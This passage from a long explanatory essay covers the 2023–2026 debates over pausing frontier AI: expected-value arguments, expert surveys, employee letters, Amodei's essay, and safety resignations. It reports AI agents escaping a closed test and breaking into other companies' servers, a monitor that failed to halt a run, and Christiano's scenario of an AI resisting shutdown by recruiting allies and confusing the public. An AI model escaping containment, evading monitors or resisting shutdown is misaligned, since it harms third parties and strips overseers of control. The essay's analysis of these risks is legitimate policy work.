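
But Christiano also told Patel that a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it. If he is right, competition is less of an obstacle to a pause than the argument implies, at least for now, because a small number of people could overcome it.

The dispute over *permanent failures* is largely about whether people could switch off a dangerous AI system. Christiano thinks a capable system could prevent a shutdown by recruiting human allies and confusing the public about whether the AI, a company or the government was to blame. Some researchers find this far-fetched. In a survey of 111 AI experts, 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly."

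People who accept all of this still disagree about what extra time would achieve. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) says that making the risk very small would take many years. The United States is not that far ahead of China, so his group wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei wants pacing but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable."

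Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks might take six to twelve months. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. If a rival stole the methods for building a superintelligence, the companies would have to keep going, even if they saw their own models becoming dangerous. He therefore wants developers to slow down before the danger is obvious. He said that "our brakes are not good enough" and that developers should slow down until they have better ones. He admits that few people share this view.

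### What a 1% chance of extinction is worth

Some people believe that building superintelligence would probably cause extinction. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, explain why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects this outcome with present methods. Unlike the institute, most people who ask for a slowdown need an argument that holds even if the probability of catastrophe is small. Bengio (2023), in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, argues that even a small chance deserves attention because the loss could be so large.

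With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million deaths on average, roughly as many as in the Second World War. That is why a 1% risk alarms people. Whether to slow down also depends on how much of the risk a delay would remove and what would be lost by delaying.

Suppose that a one-year delay would remove a tenth of the risk. Suppose also that advanced AI, once it arrives, would prevent a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million deaths each year, through better medicine for example. The delay would then cost six million lives. These are invented numbers, but they show how the sum works:

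| Chance of extinction without a delay | Average deaths from extinction | Average lives saved by the delay | Balance after the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 million | 0.8 million | −5.2 million |
| 1% | 80 million | 8 million | +2 million |
| 5% | 400 million | 40 million | +34 million |
| 10% | 800 million | 80 million | +74 million |

The delay breaks even at a probability of 0.75%, so someone who puts the probability at 1% should narrowly support the delay, and someone who puts it at 0.1% should oppose it.

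The other two assumptions matter just as much. If AI would prevent half of all deaths instead of a tenth, the break-even probability rises to 3.75%. If the delay would remove only a hundredth of the risk, it rises to 7.5%. A delay could also increase the risk by letting a more reckless developer take the lead, in which case no probability of extinction would justify it. Two people who both put the probability of extinction at 1% can therefore disagree about a pause without either making a mistake.

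Delay looks worse when money is counted as well as lives. Bengio mentions Russell's estimate that human-level AI could be worth $14 quadrillion in today's terms. At a discount rate of 5% a year, receiving that a year late costs about $670 trillion. Valuing each human life at $10 million adds $80 quadrillion to the loss from extinction, but even then the delay is worthwhile only if the original risk is above about 7%. Counting future generations strengthens the case for delay. If extinction would also prevent the lives of another 80 billion people, the break-even risk in the first calculation falls from 0.75% to about 0.07%.

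Nobody can choose between these results by measuring the probability. In the surveys of AI researchers, rewording a question could change the answer enormously. Hinton has at different times said 10% within 20 years and more than 50%. Bengio responds with a story from 1939, when the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10% and thought the conservative response was to play down the possibility, while his fellow physicist Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio thinks scientists should be cautious about what they claim, but decision-makers should take precautions while still unsure.

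Some people who would stop at a 1% risk don't weigh that risk against AI's benefits. James Koppel, who rejected even a 1% risk when the MIT students interviewed him, was setting a limit on the risk that some people may impose on everyone else. Regulators would ground an airline that crashed one flight in a hundred, however much its passengers valued their trips, and those passengers at least chose to fly. A better estimate of AI's benefits would not change the position of someone who thinks this way.

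### Whether knowing the arguments makes researchers worry

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) emailed about 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Others were doctoral students, LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the study. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety.

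Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a *controllable tool* tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. They also wanted human-level AI sooner. People who saw AI as an *uncontrollable agent* expected advanced systems to develop drives toward self-preservation and control, and wanted more caution.

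The clusters are tendencies rather than sharply separate groups. In the survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

Field also asked how well respondents knew AI safety terms, including "instrumental convergence," the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to pursue certain other goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew the term at least fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

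Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but the evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The correlation may also reflect self-selection, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about AI safety, and some work on it professionally.

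The safety researchers alone could account for most of that correlation. There were at most about ten, but their average agreement that people overstate the risks was 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 among academics, and about 1.5 standard deviations below everyone else's. If they were also 1.7 standard deviations more familiar with the term, which is a guess, this difference between groups would produce a correlation of about −.2 even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else.

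An experiment within the survey could have separated learning from self-selection. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts, three warning about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, then repeated the nine statements. Concern rose slightly, but not enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, and less than five minutes of reading is a poor substitute for knowing a subject, so the result doesn't show that arguments have no effect.

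Bengio's history suggests that both explanations are incomplete, because his concern came partly before his familiarity with the safety literature and partly after it. He had known Russell's arguments since about 2019, but they had hardly changed what he did. Seeing a capable system did move him, and he then went back to that literature.

### The case against

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at effectively zero and did not sign the pause letter. Bengio (2023) told the US Senate in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* that all three men had revised their estimates of when human-level AI would arrive, so their disagreement is not simply about timing.

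LeCun has argued in interviews and posts that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. He says people have that desire because they evolved as social animals, and engineers need not build it into machines. He has also long held that language models lack the understanding of the physical world and the planning ability that human-level AI would need. He concludes that any dangerous system would have a design nobody has yet worked out, and that engineers would make it safe as they developed it, as they did with jet engines.

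Hinton agrees with LeCun that intelligence and goals are separate. Being intelligent and "wanting what we want," he said in Toronto, are "two very different things." LeCun concludes that a brilliant machine could be harmless, but Hinton concludes that it could want something terrible. The idea of instrumental convergence supports Hinton, because an AI system wouldn't need a desire for power to resist people who stood in the way of its task. The comparison with jet engines is also less reassuring if the first serious failure could be permanent. But LeCun is confident that engineers will choose the goals well, and a thought experiment can't refute that because it is a claim about future engineering.

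In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton instead compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world gradually and under human control. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species. They argue that safety and regulation limit how fast people adopt new technology, and that high test scores are weak evidence of usefulness at work. On a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Kapoor pointed to the continuing demand for radiologists, whose work many people had expected AI to take over.

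*AI as Normal Technology* argues that controlling AI doesn't depend on giving it the right goals. The paper lists ordinary methods such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and limiting a system's access to what its task requires. These methods already protect people from software and employees whose intentions nobody can fully check.

Rapid progress in 2026 does not easily refute Narayanan and Kapoor's view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned readers not to adopt it merely because a new model, GPT-5, was disappointing. By the same reasoning, an impressive model is not enough reason to abandon it. Some evidence also supports them. Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing when METR, an organization that tests AI models, had found that progress was speeding up. Patel himself expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections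 to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he concedes that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their productivity.

Some replies object to the word "normal." *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* points out that Narayanan himself foresees systems to which chief executives could hand over most of their big decisions, and that does not sound normal. This objection is mostly about the label, since Narayanan and Kapoor count even electricity as a normal technology.

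Christiano's scenario is a more serious challenge, because it doesn't depend on adoption. Hospitals and law firms may take decades to reorganize around AI, but an AI company can put a new model to work on AI research the same day. If the models then improved one another inside a data center, they could become far more capable than people while the rest of the economy had barely changed. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that research has bottlenecks too, such as the computing power for experiments, and that a very intelligent system would still need tools and access to have any power. The GitHub incident weakens the second point, because people gave the model its access, and companies have strong commercial reasons to keep doing so.

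Narayanan and Kapoor object to slowing down partly because they think drastic interventions based on fear of superintelligence would "make things much worse" if AI turned out to be a normal technology (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). For instance, keeping powerful AI in a few hands would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to absorb many kinds of shocks.

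This objection is strongest against a long prohibition or a licensing system that only a few giant companies could satisfy. It is weaker against the halt Christiano asks for, because pausing for six to twelve months to improve security would do limited damage if he were wrong. But good security would also keep the best models with the companies that already have them, and Narayanan and Kapoor would see that as a drawback even if the halt were short.

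## Why AI company employees asked in 2026 for the means to slow down

Most of the people who asked AI companies to pause in March 2023 worked elsewhere. By July 2026, more than 1,100 of the companies' own employees were asking the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI down. In the meantime, AI had taken over much of the routine work of building AI, which these employees could see in their own jobs, and models had become capable enough to do damage nobody had asked for. The new request was also easier to sign because it did not require anyone to stop working.

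The two groups overlap a little. Robert O'Callahan, the Google engineer who had signed the pause letter, also signed in 2026. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), he gives much the same reason as before, which is that he agrees with the text.

### From Anthropic's June call to the July letter

*Recursive self-improvement* means AI doing a growing share of the work of building more capable AI. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A month later he and his colleague Marina Favaro published Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which uses company data to show how far the process had gone:

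- Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits.
- The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024.
- In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI.
- Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up some code that trains a small AI model. The average speedup was about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

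There were similar examples at other companies. OpenAI had used one of its models to cut the cost of running its services by 20%, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*.

Favaro and Clark concede that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain, and that the staff in the poll probably overestimated their own productivity. Even a small share of research left to people also limits the overall speedup. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole job would go five times as fast. At 95% it would go 20 times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times.

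Much of the remaining work is deciding what to try next. To test its models at this, Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked the models what they would have done. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. But in 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The models were becoming useful as a second opinion but were not yet ready to run the research.

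Favaro and Clark wanted frontier developers to be able to slow down or pause so that society and safety research could catch up. They expected Anthropic to do so if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Axios described Anthropic as the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was urging an industrywide pause, more than Favaro and Clark had asked for. Reporters asked OpenAI, xAI, Alphabet, Meta and Mistral whether they would join the call, but none responded immediately, according to The Nightly's *Anthropic urges AI pause, sees risk of losing control* (2026).

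On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a closed test and broken into other companies' systems. Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally," and that OpenAI had paused its model training in response, Axios reported.

The employees published their letter a week later, during a public argument between their bosses. On the same day, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against a few companies and governments controlling AI, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

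Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, in statements that thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI was more guarded and said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future." The letter was worded carefully enough to allow both positions. It also won over people who had disliked earlier letters. An OpenAI employee posting as viemccoy called it the first such letter that seemed reasonable, because it asked the government for something the companies could not do alone.

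### The reasons signers gave

By the evening of July 28, 70 of the 1,134 signers of *Pacing the Frontier* had left a public comment. Forty of those 70 gave at least one of the six reasons in this table. Some gave several, so the counts add up to more than 40.

| Reason | Comments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The race between companies or countries | 21 | Andrew Stewart (Anthropic) fears "a race that currently has no limits" |
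| Misalignment or loss of control | 14 | Xerxes Dotiwalla (Google) says nobody can test whether an AI will keep behaving well when it matters |
| Automated AI research | 11 | Nicholas Joseph (Anthropic) sees models doing more of his team's work every month |
| Society's ability to adapt | 9 | Stephanie Chan (Google) thinks AI may advance faster than states can adapt |
| Misuse and cyberattacks | 6 | An anonymous Meta employee fears round-the-clock attacks on hospitals |
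| Common knowledge | 3 | Jeff Klingner (Google) thinks coordination becomes possible once everyone knows that others want it |

Sorting the comments takes judgment, and another reader's counts might differ by two or three. Most of the other 30 comments are too general to place, saying that AI is moving too fast, that the stakes are high or that countries should cooperate. Teddy Lee of Anthropic, for example, wrote only that "seat belts and speed limits save lives."

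The race is the most common reason, but it mainly explains why the signers turned to the government and doesn't show what they feared. Twelve of the 21 people who mention it also give one of the other reasons, and loss of control is the most common of these.

The comments about automated research are the most informative, because some of the writers describe how their own work had changed. Joseph, who leads the team that trains the base models behind Claude, says the models now design and analyze experiments as well as write code. Alex Cloud, also at Anthropic, used to write his own code and ask Claude for suggestions. A year later he wrote none, and Claude ran experiments for him faster than he could. In 2023, few people inside the companies and nobody outside them could have given such an account.

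David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told Nolan that misalignment and recursive self-improvement "kind of go hand in hand," since it would be insane to let AI build its successors without knowing that it was aligned. But someone can fear very fast progress without expecting AI to turn against anyone, and the comments only partly support Krueger's view. Of the 11 people who raise automated research, two or three also clearly raise loss of control, while five say that society may not be ready.

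The concern behind the letter was older than the July security incident, though the incident seems an obvious trigger and Nolan presents it as one. Anthropic had called for a pause mechanism seven weeks before the disclosure. Only one of the 70 comments mentions the incident, by Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta. None of the 15 commenters from OpenAI does, but they may have been reluctant to embarrass their employer in public, so their silence is weak evidence that the incident didn't matter to them.

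Signers also differed over how urgent it was to slow down. David Clyde of OpenAI feared every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace was dangerous yet but wanted the option to slow down in case it became so. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, thought that pacing might never be necessary and could do more harm than good if governments designed it badly. At least seven commenters warned about the harm a badly designed slowdown could do, more than warned about misuse. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, for example, signed partly because he thought that many proposals for a pause would put AI in a few hands, and that a mechanism invented during a crisis would be a bad one.

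The commenters are a small, self-selected group, and some companies are overrepresented among them. Meta's employees were 5% of the signers but wrote 20% of the comments, while Anthropic's were 47% and wrote 31%. Perhaps the Meta signers felt more need to explain themselves because their chief executive was arguing for something else. Almost a quarter of all signers were anonymous, but they left only five comments, so the table mostly shows what people were willing to say under their own names, where colleagues could read it.

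### Jobs, privacy and deepfakes

The commenters rarely mention near-term harms. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic is the only one to name labor markets, in a list that also includes democratic institutions and the environment. Mathieu Lariviere of Meta is the only one to mention privacy. A few others refer loosely to economic shocks, and nobody mentions deepfakes or misinformation. If the commenters had raised these concerns as often as the researchers in the University College London survey did, about five would have mentioned jobs, three privacy and six misinformation.

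The difference is large, but the survey asked researchers what worried them most, while these commenters were explaining why they had signed a text about automated AI research, so anyone who also worried about deepfakes had no reason to mention them. Alex Irpan, who had signed the court brief supporting Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, also signed *Pacing the Frontier* without commenting. OpenAI's signers include a labor economist.

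The 2023 letter appealed to people with almost any worry about AI. The 2026 letter was narrower, and so were the reasons people gave for signing it. Those reasons explain why employees wanted the means to slow down, but they are a poor guide to what else the employees cared about.

### Why a company that wants a slowdown still races

Axios called the companies' situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma," in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The label may not fit every company.

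Suppose two equally strong AI companies each decide whether to slow down or race. If they make the same choice, they split the market and each gains 50 points. If only one races, it gains 80 and the other gains 20. Each company also subtracts points for the danger of a catastrophe, which is smallest when both slow down and largest when both race. The table compares a company with moderate fears to one that takes the danger 2.4 times as seriously.

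| What happens | Company with moderate fears | Company with greater fears |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 50 − 5 = 45 | 50 − 12 = 38 |
| It races and its rival slows down | 80 − 20 = 60 | 80 − 48 = 32 |
| It slows down and its rival races | 20 − 20 = 0 | 20 − 48 = −28 |
| Both race | 50 − 30 = 20 | 50 − 72 = −22 |

The company with moderate fears does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival slows down, racing gives it 60 instead of 45, and if the rival races, racing gives it 20 instead of 0. A rival with the same fears will reason the same way, so both companies race and get 20 each, although they could have had 45 each by slowing down together.

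The company with greater fears would rather slow down if its rival does (38 against 32), but it still races if its rival races (−22 against −28). If it stopped alone, it would lose most of its market and remove only a third of the danger. With these numbers, it slows down only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

Klingner's comment about common knowledge makes sense for companies of this second kind. A letter with many signers from every large company gives each of them more reason to expect that the others would join a slowdown. The same news gives a company with moderate fears a reason to race, because it can take more of the market if a rival slows down.

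It isn't clear which kind of company the real AI companies are. Anthropic said it would expect to slow down if others verifiably did so, which is what a company with greater fears would say. But Favaro and Clark also wrote that the incentive to break an agreement quietly would be "enormous," because whoever carried on could inherit the lead. A company can also say it would slow down and then carry on anyway.

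This uncertainty is a good reason to involve a government. Inspections can reassure a company with greater fears that its rivals have slowed down. In the example, a company with moderate fears would still do better by racing, even with inspections, unless racing brought a fine of more than 20 points. Private companies can't fine one another, and they may not be free to agree on a slowdown, since antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Chan and another signer, Geoff Penington of OpenAI, both named antitrust as an obstacle.

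More participants make the problem harder. If a company has four rivals and any one of them could spoil a slowdown by racing, each rival must be about 84% likely to slow down for there to be an even chance that all four do. Some rivals are also in China, where US law doesn't apply. Favaro and Clark note that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

O'Callahan is more hopeful about China. He argues that its government has its own obvious interest in keeping AI under control, and that outsiders would notice if the leading Chinese companies stopped publishing their models for anyone to download. But a company could keep publishing weaker models while it secretly trained a stronger one. O'Callahan accepts that both sides would need a system for verifying an agreement, and that such a system would be very hard to build. He also asks people who want to win the AI race at what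 point they would have won.

### Amodei's two reasons

Dario Amodei signed the employees' letter, but by September he wanted companies to slow down, not just prepare to. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that he published his essay on September 12, a few days after an Anthropic employee resigned over safety.

Amodei (2026) begins *We Must Pace the Frontier* with what people would lose from a delay. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He still concludes that companies must improve their models more slowly, and he gives two reasons.

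The first is recursive self-improvement. He writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. If nobody restrains this process, AI could advance too fast for people to understand and control it.

His second reason is the July incident. The damage was small, but he argues that an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He doesn't regard the incident as one company's failure, because other companies, including Anthropic, had had similar but less severe incidents.

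The two reasons depend on each other. Fast progress would be less worrying if AI behaved well, and developers would have time to fix occasional bad behavior if progress were slow. Amodei's argument therefore relies on alignment improving more slowly than capabilities. That isn't certain, because companies have strong reasons to prevent another incident. But Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote in his comment on the July letter that safety teams already "have to sprint" to prevent new risks every few months. He expected them to run into a problem that needed more time.

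Amodei also lists economic disruption among the serious risks of AI, but it is not one of the two things that changed his mind. The employees who commented in July were similar in this respect.

Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably. Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. But he objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive wants to slow.

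### Whether a pause made sense in 2023

Amodei thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. That year's models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He writes that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he thinks current models offer endless insight into what can go wrong, and that an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger.

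He has a good case when it comes to research on misbehaving agents. According to Anthropic, its best model in March 2024 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and two years later its best model could complete tasks that take 12 hours. Researchers in 2023 had few agents worth studying, and some critics of the pause letter said at the time that a halt would leave researchers testing their ideas on models that already behaved fairly well.

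But the 2023 letter did answer his question. Fortune reported at the time that the letter called for spending the months on improving existing models, on audited safety protocols and on new regulation. Amodei's own plan begins with giving outside evaluators access to the companies. Anthropic could have offered that three years earlier, because a company can let auditors in without first having a deceptive model. He also says slowing down would give the public more time to decide how to use AI, which was just as true in 2023.

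Extra time helps alignment research more once there are revealing models to study, but a treaty or a regulator takes years to build however capable the models are. Favaro and Clark point out that the inspection systems for nuclear weapons took decades, and they add that "we don't have that long" for AI. Because these institutions take so long to build, there is a strong argument for having started in 2023.

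This argument is weaker support for a pause in 2023. Governments and companies could have begun that work while training continued, which is what the employees asked for in 2026. A six-month halt might also have delayed AI progress by less than six months, since chips would have kept improving and developers could have caught up afterwards. The letter's supporters could reply that governments rarely prepare without pressure. The Future of Life Institute intended the pause partly to create that pressure.

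Amodei's question also does not apply to many of the people who signed. Most of the signers Struckman and Kupiec interviewed did not expect a pause and wanted to draw attention to the speed of development, so they did not need a plan for the extra months.

The remaining disagreement is about when to act. Amodei thinks a slowdown became worthwhile once models were capable enough to show how they fail. After the companies ignored its letter, the Future of Life Institute complained that even careful companies keep experimenting until the results are "manifestly dangerous, and only then" consider a pause. OpenAI paused its training in July 2026, after its agents broke into other companies' systems.

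## Self-interest, conscience and the cost of speaking out

None of the letters mentions what its signers might gain from it. Critics say that AI companies warn about their own products to advertise them, burden smaller rivals with rules, or hold back competitors who are ahead. Each charge fits some of the people who have called for a slowdown. But in September and October 2026, a few people gave up money or a job to issue the same warning, and self-interest is a poor explanation for what they did.

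### How a company could gain from a warning

A warning can serve as an advertisement. If a company says its product might one day end the world, investors may conclude that the product is powerful and valuable. Critics accused OpenAI of advertising in this way as early as 2019, when it got a great deal of publicity for holding back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months because people might misuse it. They repeated the charge in May 2023, when the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement.

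Warning that it may lose control of its product would be an odd way for an AI company to advertise, because it makes customers nervous and gives legislators a reason to step in. The charge that such statements are marketing is more plausible when a company talks vaguely about the power of future AI, which flatters the company, than when it admits that its safety methods are inadequate.

Other critics suspect *regulatory capture*, in which rules end up serving the firms they should restrain. On November 30, 2026, Amodei published a plan for federal rules that included mandatory risk assessments and audits. David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called it "regulatory capture." *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that the rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and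 would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

Suppose the rules required assessments and audits that cost every developer $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a startup with $40 million would spend half. The large company might welcome the rules even if it didn't believe AI was dangerous, because they would cost it little and could drive the startup out of business.

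Legislators could avoid most of this by exempting small developers. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones anyone can download and modify. The more of those models a rule covers, the stronger Sacks's objection becomes.

The same worry exists on the political left. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Unlike Sacks, who uses the risk of capture to argue against the rules, Noah uses it to argue that someone other than those companies should write them.

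A company that is behind has a different reason to want a pause, because its rivals would have to stop while it caught up. Elon Musk is the usual example. He incorporated an AI company in Nevada on March 9, 2023, about two weeks before the date on the pause letter he signed. The company had no model yet and did not release its first chatbot, Grok, until that November, so a six-month pause on models beyond GPT-4 would have stopped OpenAI without hindering Musk. But Musk had been warning publicly about AI since 2014, and he gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. He may well have been sincere and also have seen that a pause would benefit him.

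These charges don't fit together well. A pause that let others catch up would hurt a leading company, and expensive audits would hurt one that is behind. Yet on September 12, 2026, the four biggest AI labs all came out within nine hours of one another in favor of a slower pace for their own models, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). A critic could still find a separate selfish reason for each of them. But if a company looks equally selfish whether it opposes rules or asks for them, the charge of self-interest doesn't explain much about what it does.

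### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle explained in a 1983 article how sincere and self-interested people can end up supporting the same rule. Some American states prohibited shops from selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they profited from having no legal competition on Sundays. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws. Yandle, who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, thought that regulation lasts longest when it has both kinds of supporter.

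In June 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen applied the idea of "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI. He cast people who sincerely feared AI as the Baptists, and chief executives who would make more money behind regulatory barriers as the bootleggers. Andreessen had a financial interest too, because his firm invests in AI startups, which such barriers could hurt.

Baptists and bootleggers both want a ban on alcohol sales, but Baptists want the police to arrest bootleggers, while bootleggers want the police to watch only the shops. The details of the AI rules people support can reveal their motives in the same way. Someone who fears extinction should want strict enforcement against the most capable models, including those of their own company. A company that only wants protection from rivals would prefer expensive paperwork that never stops it from releasing anything.

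The comparison is less useful for judging individuals. Yandle's bootleggers presumably didn't care about sobriety, but the head of an AI company, such as Musk, could both fear AI and profit from its regulation.

### Regret, duty and loyalty

Conscience can also move people to speak out, and Bengio was moved partly by regret. In the open letter *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, dated October 8, 2026, Bengio (2026) writes that he used to play down his colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the possibility that his life's work might do harm. He calls this motivated reasoning and says he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He now wonders whether the world would be better off if he and others had listened much earlier.

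A person who feels guilty about ignoring a danger may also overestimate it later, because a dramatic warning is a way to make amends. Bengio has at least described how his own motives once misled him, which most people on either side of this debate have not done.

A sense of professional duty is clearest in David Robinson, who worked at OpenAI for three and a half years. He led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, which 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* describes at length in Chinese, he wrote that he had never met a colleague there with practical experience of flying planes safely or keeping nuclear reactors from melting down. Robinson had seen the work from inside, but his objection is close to what Alan Winfield and Andrew Barto told the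 MIT students in 2023, when they compared AI developers unfavorably with railway and bridge engineers.

Loyalty to colleagues may make people defend a coworker who has spoken out, but it can also keep them in their jobs. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in a passage from *Time* that Bengio quotes. Coxon said people had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was to make their own work as safe as possible. Someone in that position may feel that by leaving they would abandon the people trying hardest to prevent a disaster.

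### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage of training a model. After three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, he announced on X on September 8, 2026, that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives," according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

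Stanciuc explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not claim it was fake, and that he thought private companies should not be making such a decision alone. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. But he expected it might have to, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also thought that people at the company were sometimes excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this helped them justify pushing ahead.

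Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to."

Hubinger and Coxon hardly disagree about the danger, but Hubinger stayed and Coxon left. Leaving is therefore a poor measure of how afraid someone is. The decision also depends on whether they think they can do more good inside the company and how responsible they feel for what it does while they work there.

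### Robinson's departure from OpenAI

Robinson resigned less than a month later. In his essay, excerpted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error," releasing products, looking for problems and improving its safeguards. He argued that this method guarantees periodic failures, and that "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable."

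He gave an example from inside the company. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then strengthened its security, but its defenses soon failed again. According to 新智元, the monitoring system raised an alarm but did not shut the model down, and the training run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster.

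OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). That doesn't address Robinson's main complaint about fixing problems only after they appear.

Some readers were also suspicious because of the money involved. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 quotes a commenter who wanted everyone who quits an AI company over conscience to disclose how much equity they hold and how much they have cashed out. The commenter joked that people find their moral compass once their descendants no longer need to work. Robinson had been at OpenAI long enough to have earned a good deal of equity, so leaving may have been financially easier for him than for a newcomer. But wealth also makes it easier to act on a sincere belief, and a rich employee who resigns may have held that belief all along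 and only recently become able to afford to leave.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

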